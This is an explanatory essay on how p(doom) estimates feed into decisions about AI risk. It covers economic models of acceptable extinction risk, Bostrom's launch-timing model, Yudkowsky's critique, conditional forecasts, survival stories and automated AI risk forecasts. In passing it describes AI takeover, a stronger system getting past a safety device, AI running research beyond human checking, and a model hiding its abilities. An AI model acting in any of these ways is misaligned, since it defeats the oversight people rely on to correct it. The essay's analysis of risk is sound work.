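Economists have tried to work out how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting in return for what AI could do for people. Suppose humanity must either build superintelligence or give it up for good. Let *B* be what people gain if all goes well, *L* what they lose in a catastrophe, and *p* the probability of catastrophe if they build. Building is the better bet if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

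(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*

This is the same as requiring *p* to be below *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, the threshold is 10%. Someone whose estimate is 5% should want to build, and someone at 20% or 90% should not, so the people at 20% and 90% agree about this choice. If the gain were as large as the loss, the threshold would be 50% and they would disagree.

The *p* here assumes that people build superintelligence. An overall p(doom) also allows for the chance that they never do, so it can be lower than the *p* that the threshold applies to.

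### Level and reduction

Few people decide whether humanity builds superintelligence, but many more have to choose which protective measure to work on or fund. That choice should depend on how much each measure lowers the risk. Cutting a risk from 50% to 49.9% does a tenth as much good as cutting one from 5% to 4%, although the first world is far more dangerous.

Timothy Gowers calculates that mathematicians would save over eight million lives on average if they lowered the risk by 0.1%, and his calculation doesn't need an overall probability. He advises an institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal. Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow AI down would probably help far more, and that comparison doesn't need an overall probability either.

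The calculation works only if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of the existing risk, they would save about four million lives on average at a risk of 50%, but only about 80,000 at a risk of 1%. Many measures probably work in this proportional way. For example, a test that catches one dangerous system in ten does more good when dangerous systems are common. People need to know the overall risk to work out how much such a measure is worth.

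The size of the probability also affects how much attention a person should give the problem. Gowers had long worried more about climate change, and had put off thinking hard about AI partly because of where that might lead. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance.

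### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, used standard economic tools in *The A.I. Dilemma* to analyze whether to build advanced AI. The paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Jones supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, then keeps the standard of living it has reached.

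Jones gives an example in which each extra year of AI permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which is about six times the average American's annual consumption. The 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the extra year is worth it. If the risk is 2% a year, the equivalent loss is 12%, and people should never switch the AI on. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

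At 1% a year, people should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them. How quickly this happens depends on a number economists call γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

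With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer and carry a 4% chance of extinction.

In a second version, the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt the technology. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and people live twice as long | Unlimited consumption at once |
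|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% because it adds little to the value of a year of life under ordinary growth. With γ at 2, if a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6 units, a year with unlimited consumption is worth 7. Ordinary growth without AI would bring the average to about 6.5, once later years are discounted. So *L* is 6.5, *B* is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.5 / 7, or about 7%.

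This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because a second century of life can be as good as the first. That is why the middle column is so much higher when γ is 2 or 3.

If Dario Amodei's 25% had been an estimate of extinction, the risk would be worth taking in every case in the top row, and in every row if AI doubled people's lifespans. With γ at 2 and ordinary lifespans, it would be about five times the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth. Geoffrey Hinton's figure of over 50% is above both the 35% and 4.9% thresholds, while his 10–20% is above only the 4.9% one. Whether it matters which figure he believes therefore depends partly on γ.

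Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden some cases where a pause would be best.

### Four probabilities and a price

A model can also start from the separate steps that lead to doom. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four, each conditional on the ones before:

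- *p*₁: within some fixed period, AI arrives that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- *p*₂: it takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- *p*₄: its goals are good at first but later go wrong, and nobody can correct them.

The last two are alternative routes to catastrophe, so:

p(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄]

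Growiec and Prettner then chose values that together come close to the totals published by well-known people. They ask readers not to attribute the components to those people, who never gave any. The last column below, calculated from the same four numbers, shows the chance that AI takes over and everything goes well, which they call cornucopia.

| Scenario, with the published figure it imitates | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Doom | Cornucopia |
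|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Yudkowsky, over 95%) | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | 0% |
| Aligned ASI Possible (Hinton, 50%) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 15% |
| Radically Agnostic (Bengio, 20%) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| Machines of Loving Grace (Amodei, 10–25%) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| Grok Will Know Better (Musk, 10–20%) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |
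| Nothing Ever Changes (superforecasters, 0.38%) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.6% |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI (LeCun, under 0.01%) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The scenarios that imitate Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk both have a p(doom) of 15–20%, but the Musk scenario has ten times the chance of cornucopia. In this model, growth explodes only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Someone who knew only the p(doom) of each scenario would miss most of the difference between them.

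In Growiec and Prettner's main case, growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and the parameter Jones calls γ is 1.5. The largest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept for cornucopia is then 0.28%. That limit rises to 45% if γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if γ is 2. In the main case, people should accept even certain extinction if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover.

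The 0.28% depends heavily on how well off people are to begin with. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, people already have nearly all the wellbeing that consumption can provide, and a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure of six in the same formula would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

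Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people should pay to remove the risk if nobody can stop AI development. Here they set γ at 1, which makes people more willing to gamble. Removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would still be worth giving up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever. Consumption in this scenario grows so fast that giving up seven eighths of it would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise be.

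They add that even at Yann LeCun's very low estimate of 0.01%, people should pay at least 10% of consumption every year. This is a mistake, because the calculation uses a 1% chance that AI is misaligned and a 1% chance that it goes wrong later, but assumes that it has already taken over. In the LeCun scenario, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance of happening, which brings the total risk down to 0.01%. By the same method, removing an immediate risk of 0.01% would be worth about 0.2% of consumption. That would still be far more than the roughly $50 million that, according to a figure they cite, the world spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

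The value of removing a risk isn't the right amount to spend on it, because the money might not remove it. In a second paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, accounts for this by multiplying three things:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years' consumption for the value of the rest of a person's life, the answer is 1.8%. In the full model, where the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, without counting future generations. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID, which killed about 0.3% of people.

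In this formula, the best amount to spend depends on both the initial risk and how much spending reduces it. Halving the initial risk to 0.5% cuts the best amount to 8.3% of GDP. If spending did nothing to reduce the risk, the best amount would be zero, however high p(doom) was.

### When to launch

Bostrom (2026), the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), accepts far larger risks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone still dies of old age and disease. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

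The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. So *L* is 40, *B* is 1,360, and launching at once is better than never launching if the chance of killing everyone is below 1,360 / 1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

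People could also launch later, after more work on safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for different starting risks and different rates of safety progress, where 10% progress means that each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk:

| Risk if launched today | No progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
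| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | Launch now | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | Never | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |

If progress cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would die that year who could have survived the launch. It is therefore best to launch immediately if the starting risk is 5%, and after 9.4 years if it is 50%.

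A more accurate p(doom) is therefore very useful in some parts of the table and nearly useless in others. With 10% progress, the difference between 20% and 50% changes the wait by almost nine years, but the difference between 80% and 99% changes it by only two. With no progress, everyone from 5% to 80% should do the same thing, because waiting wouldn't make AI any safer. (This changes if people value each future year of life 3% less than the one before. At a 50% risk with no progress, they should then never launch.)

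Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Two people with the same p(doom) could still reasonably disagree about when to deploy it, because someone old or ill has less time to wait than someone young and healthy.

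### Objections to the models

All these models take the probability of catastrophe as an input. If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right that the available figures have no basis, then neither does any recommendation that relies on them. The thresholds are less vulnerable to this objection because calculating them doesn't require a p(doom).

But the thresholds vary even more than the forecasts do. They run from about 0.001% in one of Growiec and Prettner's cases to 97% in Bostrom's simplest one, while the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction between 0.25% and 12%. Someone who thinks building superintelligence has a 3% chance of killing everyone should build it by Bostrom's reckoning, but not by the main case in *The Economics of p(doom)*. To reach the same decision, people who agree on the 3% would also have to agree on what more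 money and longer lives are worth.

They would also have to agree on how much future people count. Giving the future more weight doesn't always lower the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because all the later generations would live longer too. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, even though there could still be future generations after the second disaster. He admits that many people's instincts are different.

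Bostrom's waiting times change even more for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. His main reason not to wait is that about one person in forty dies each year, which hardly matters on this view. The reason not to wait is instead the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety progress cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% is about 29 years instead of eight months. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper leaves out considerations like this, and that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to include them. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*).

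An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational even for humanity as a whole. It also found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk, which is worrying if a few such people make the decision for everyone.

A forecast that already includes society's response creates a different problem. Suppose the risk is 30% if governments do nothing and 5% if they regulate AI, and a forecaster thinks they are 90% likely to regulate. The forecaster's p(doom) is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. A minister who would regulate only if the risk exceeded 10% might conclude that regulation is unnecessary, even though the figure is low only because the forecaster expected the minister to regulate.

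Jones's spending model avoids the problem by separating the risk before spending from the risk after it. In the main case, spending 15.8% of GDP lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Someone who mistook 0.67% for the risk before spending and entered it into the model would spend too little. People who publish p(doom) figures seldom make this distinction. Sundar Pichai, for example, was optimistic partly because he expected people to respond to the danger. Anyone using his view to decide how strongly to respond would first need to know what he thought would happen if people didn't respond.

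## Yudkowsky's substitute question and other replacements

In the late-2025 thread on X where Eliezer Yudkowsky compared p(doom) to the "AI timelines" that people swap at parties, he also explained what he thought was wrong with it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his five reasons:

- A useful figure would give the chance of doom if people take some particular action.
- People with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen.
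- The numbers are rough guesses, and forcing intuitions into that form "may do violence to your own mind".
- Most people have never had the basic training in calibration that they would need to give a meaningful figure.
- The number works socially as a "weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates show how much a single figure can leave out, but readers disagreed about whether numbers get in the way of thinking. One replied that numbers make beliefs clearer and let people check them for consistency. Another sided with Yudkowsky and compared p(doom) to an average. In this reader's example, two people at a party who both say their average is seven will probably think they agree, though they may have averaged completely different numbers. They were better off before they spoke, the reader argued, because they at least knew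 that they knew nothing about each other's numbers.

Yudkowsky had given similar advice in 2008, when he wrote that "numbers should come from numbers". He hasn't always followed it, as the estimate he gave Greg Egan shows.

### The smallest policy that would work

Yudkowsky suggested asking people instead for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they believe would stop AI from causing extinction.

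The answers can be very informative. One commenter, who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence for long, gave two. If AGI requires models far larger than today's, the minimum policy is a permanent worldwide halt, which the United States and China would enforce by military treaty. If someone could turn an existing model into AGI for under $50 million, there may be no policy that works. A listener learns what the commenter fears, what they want done, and which fact about costs would change the answer, none of which they would learn from "My p(doom) is 80%."

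The user 1a3orn asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since it could be a UN treaty, a rule from American regulators, or an idea that somehow occurs to the top 20 people at the top 20 labs. 1a3orn also asked why there should be only one, when several weak measures might work together. Someone answered that a combination of measures is also a policy, which seems right.

The phrase "necessary and sufficient" also creates a logical problem. If a treaty would be enough by itself, and so would a ban on the largest data centres, then neither is necessary and the question has no answer. One reader avoids this by asking instead for "a minimal sufficient policy", meaning any policy that would work but would fail if you removed part of it.

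Other readers objected that prevention is a matter of degree. They asked whether a policy counts if it leaves a 10% chance of extinction, or only if it leaves 1%. A defender called this a quibble, since someone who suggests replacing the hinge on a broken door needn't add that this will only probably work. The reply was that doors are much easier to predict than history. Nobody could have said in 1875, 1920 or 1945 what minimum policy would keep Germany from invading France for the next 50 years, though people could have discussed which policies favoured peace. The objection is a good one. Yudkowsky could meet it by asking for the smallest policy that would bring the risk below 1%, but then he would be asking for a probability again.

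One commenter saw nothing wrong with asking for P(AI takeover), and thought it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of a takeover without giving an overall estimate. Takeover is at least a more definite outcome than doom. According to another comment in the thread, the most valuable probabilities are conditional on how misaligned AI turns out to be and what people do about it. This is close to Yudkowsky's first reason.

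The policy question is also harder to answer than p(doom), because it requires some knowledge of politics as well as AI. It is too long for party conversation, and someone suggested shortening it to "What's your min(pol)?"

### Present conditions and present techniques

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* proposes a smaller change, which is to give both the overall p(doom) and the chance of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". This separates how hard the problem is from how well people will handle it.

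Suppose two people both have a p(doom) of 30%. Ann thinks that building superintelligence with present techniques would be 90% likely to end in doom, but sees only a one in three chance that anyone will do it, and no danger if nobody does. Ben is certain that companies will build it with present techniques, and thinks the chance of doom is then 30%. Ann should care most about stopping companies from building it this way, whereas Ben should care most about improving the techniques.

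One reader objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, because the techniques will have changed by then. The reader argued that the figure could therefore greatly overstate the real risk, and that listeners will confuse it with a forecast. Similar figures have caused this confusion. When Christiano said in November 2026 that building AI as quickly as possible would mean an even chance of AI takeover, the opening of Futurism's article left out the condition. The conditional wording works better in a conversation, where someone can ask what it means, than in a headline.

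### Forecasting a choice

A 2026 LessWrong post makes a fuller case for conditions. The writer asks how likely you are to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An observer could sensibly estimate this, but you should be asking yourself whether you want to say it. The writer thinks p(doom) is fatalistic because it treats humanity as an observer of its own decisions. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* had similarly complained that the term sounds like a constant of nature.

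Forecasts like this can also interfere with cooperation. If you tell your spouse that you see an 8% chance of divorce within five years, your spouse may take it as a lack of commitment and answer with 14%, which makes you more pessimistic. The writer thinks something similar happens when the head of a company or country predicts that rivals won't slow down, because the rivals infer that the speaker doesn't intend to slow down either.

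A low figure can mislead too. Some people told the writer that theirs was low only because they expected humanity to slow down, but anyone who hears just the number may think slowing down is unnecessary.

One reader replied that a forecast can already take your own behaviour into account. For example, the reader was alone in a room with no reason to speak, and so saw almost no chance of saying "Zimbabwe". The writer accepted that this is fine once you have made a choice, but said that a forecast can hide the fact that you have a choice.

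The same reader also argued that one person's actions barely change p(doom), even if they put all their effort into bringing about or preventing an international agreement. Others answered that many people's choices add up, and that a lot of people would put the risk much lower if governments acted together.

Both sides are right, but about different people. Someone deciding whether to save for a pension needs an overall probability, because they can take the world's response as given. A president deciding whether to sign a treaty can't take it as given, because that decision is part of the response.

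### Probabilities that depend on a policy

A president deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI could ask for two probabilities of catastrophe, one if the country signs and one if it doesn't. The difference shows how much a forecaster thinks the treaty would help, which matters more for choosing between measures than the overall risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts made a similar pair of estimates, and thought a global AI catastrophe would be roughly five times as likely if AI improved rapidly as if it improved slowly.

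But these pairs are easy to misread. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe, and that governments mostly sign treaties when they are frightened:

| | Chance of a treaty | Doom with a treaty | Doom without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| AI is fairly safe | 10% | 1% | 2% |

The treaty halves the risk in both cases. Yet the probability of doom is about 18% given a treaty and about 9% given no treaty, because most treaties happen in the dangerous case. Someone who compared the two might conclude that treaties double the risk. The president should therefore ask what would happen if the country signed tomorrow, whatever its reasons, rather than how likely doom is in futures where a treaty exists.

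Only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked, because the country either signs or doesn't. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

### Scenarios

Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much, and gives an example from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book *Scenarios*. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about what kind of machines would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not have foreseen that customers would want laptops and game consoles, and Harford says they should have hired a science-fiction writer.

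A p(doom) of 20% could leave a government in the same position, not knowing whether to prepare for an engineered plague or for companies gradually handing all their decisions to AI. A scenario describes one such future in enough detail for people to look for early signs of it and think about how to prevent it.

Almost anyone can contribute a scenario, including people who refuse to give probabilities. But adding details makes a story more convincing while making it less likely to come true. A plague that begins with a stolen AI model is easier to picture than a plague from any cause, but it is less probable. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread recommended using scenarios alongside numbers, which makes sense because together they show what to worry about and how much.

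### Survival stories

Most scenarios about AI risk describe how a catastrophe could happen. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could avoid one. They give four main answers:

- **Technical plateau:** extremely powerful AI proves too hard to build.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** people build it, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
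- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

Doom happens only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of saving humanity once the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance puts doom at 1 in 10,000, and a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance puts it at 66%. Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio of their chances of doom. Their chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ only about threefold.

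Under this method, optimists have to explain their estimates as much as pessimists do. Someone who is 80% sure that nobody will ever build extremely powerful AI must also believe there is a 75% chance that alignment or oversight would work if somebody did, in order to reach a p(doom) of 5%. They have to say which reason for optimism they are relying on, and others can ask why.

The individual answers are more useful than the p(doom) they produce. One of the paper's imaginary forecasters gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%, which makes p(doom) 21.6%. If the chances of a ban and alignment were swapped, p(doom) would be the same, but the forecaster should put much more hope in a ban.

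Those hopes can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues therefore want some people to prepare to use accidents to bring about bans. They later clarified that they don't support causing accidents.

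Their totals aren't comparable with most published figures. They cover a few thousand years, and count as doom a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

The philosopher Leonard Dung replied that the method gives only an upper limit on the risk, because there may be other ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might all have bad goals but keep one another in check, much as no single person has been able to conquer or kill everyone else. If this had a 20% chance of saving us after the other four stories failed, the 6.25% above would fall to 5%. Arguments that describe particular routes to doom, like Joseph Carlsmith's, give only a lower limit, because they leave out other routes. Dung suggests using both methods and treating a lower limit above the upper one as proof of a mistake.

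Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle and were happy to add a fifth story, but doubted that they had missed much. They compared their method to listing the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on the list. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why guests stay away, but nobody has experience of surviving superintelligence. Dung's limits also hold only if the numbers behind them are right.

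### Harms small enough to count

Harford says that forecasters can usually define an event, "set a deadline and wait", but this is of little use when the event is human extinction. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, partly gets round this by also asking about smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO takes forecasts from the four AI models that score highest on a general index of AI abilities, with no more than one from each family, and reports the median.

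Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and gives brief reasons for its forecasts, which AIRO updates every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The questions cover epidemics, hacking and misaligned AI, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. For the largest disasters, the institute had put similar questions to a panel of human experts a few months earlier:

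| Event | Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | AI models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| | Human experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity | AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| | Human experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |

Harford gives slightly different AI figures, under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The weekly updates may explain the difference. The models also disagreed with one another, with answers for 2050 from 1.5% to 7.5%. All of them are well below Evan Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 at more than 10%. (The institute's announcement contrasts its forecasts with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of extinction. Amodei's phrase was "really, really badly".)

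AIRO also covers the case where AI advances faster than expected. Each model's estimate of catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high on the assumption that the best AI in March 2027 would score at the high end of that model's forecast.

One reason to take these numbers seriously is that an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July. But every model overestimated the probability of rare events in the experiment with replayed SimCity games, and the deaths of 800 million people would be a very rare event. The models may also find published p(doom) figures when they search the web, and so count the same opinions again, as people do when they defer to one another.

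People can check only the forecasts of smaller harms. If AIRO says that several kinds of costly accident are 10% likely each year, its record will soon start to show whether that is about right. It is harder to know what a good record would imply about extinction, because a rise in accidents might mean that companies are losing control of their systems, or it might lead to the ban that Cappelen and colleagues hope for.

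### Asking one person everything

Suppose that Dana, an official in a technology ministry, defines doom as AI killing everyone or permanently taking power by 2050. She might answer like this:

| Question | Dana's answer | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| What is your p(doom)? | 17% | She takes the danger seriously |
| And if someone builds superintelligence soon, with present techniques? | 60% | She thinks present techniques are poor, but expects something to improve |
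| And with or without a US–Chinese treaty limiting the largest AI models? | 5% with, 25% without | The treaty would remove 20 points of risk |
| What is a minimal sufficient policy? | That treaty, with inspectors in data centres | She accepts a remaining risk of 5%, and thinks a treaty without inspections would fail |
| How would doom happen? | Companies let AI run their research until nobody can check it | She is more worried about research labs than about terrorists |
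| What might save us? | Technical plateau 30%, a ban 20%, alignment 50%, oversight 40% | Her greatest hope is alignment |
| Will AI cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage by the end of 2030? | 10% | Others can check this in 2031 |
| What would change your p(doom)? | Catching a widely used model hiding its abilities would double the odds | She would then say 29% |

The last question comes from a reply to Yudkowsky's thread. It lets people exchange evidence without first agreeing on a starting point. If a discovery doubles the odds of doom, someone at 1% should move to about 2%, and Dana should move from 17% to 29%.

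Dana can also check her answers against one another. If she thinks the treaty is 40% likely, her overall figure should be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%, which it is. Her survival stories give 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 17% again. Real people's answers would seldom match so well, and people might learn more from working out why their answers differ than they did from the original number.

A minister with time for only one more question should ask Dana for her figures with and without the treaty, because the minister may have to decide whether to support it. An AI researcher would learn more from her survival stories, which show where she thinks further work could help. A journalist who wants to know whether to trust her should ask what she predicts for 2030, though one correct forecast wouldn't show that the 17% was right.
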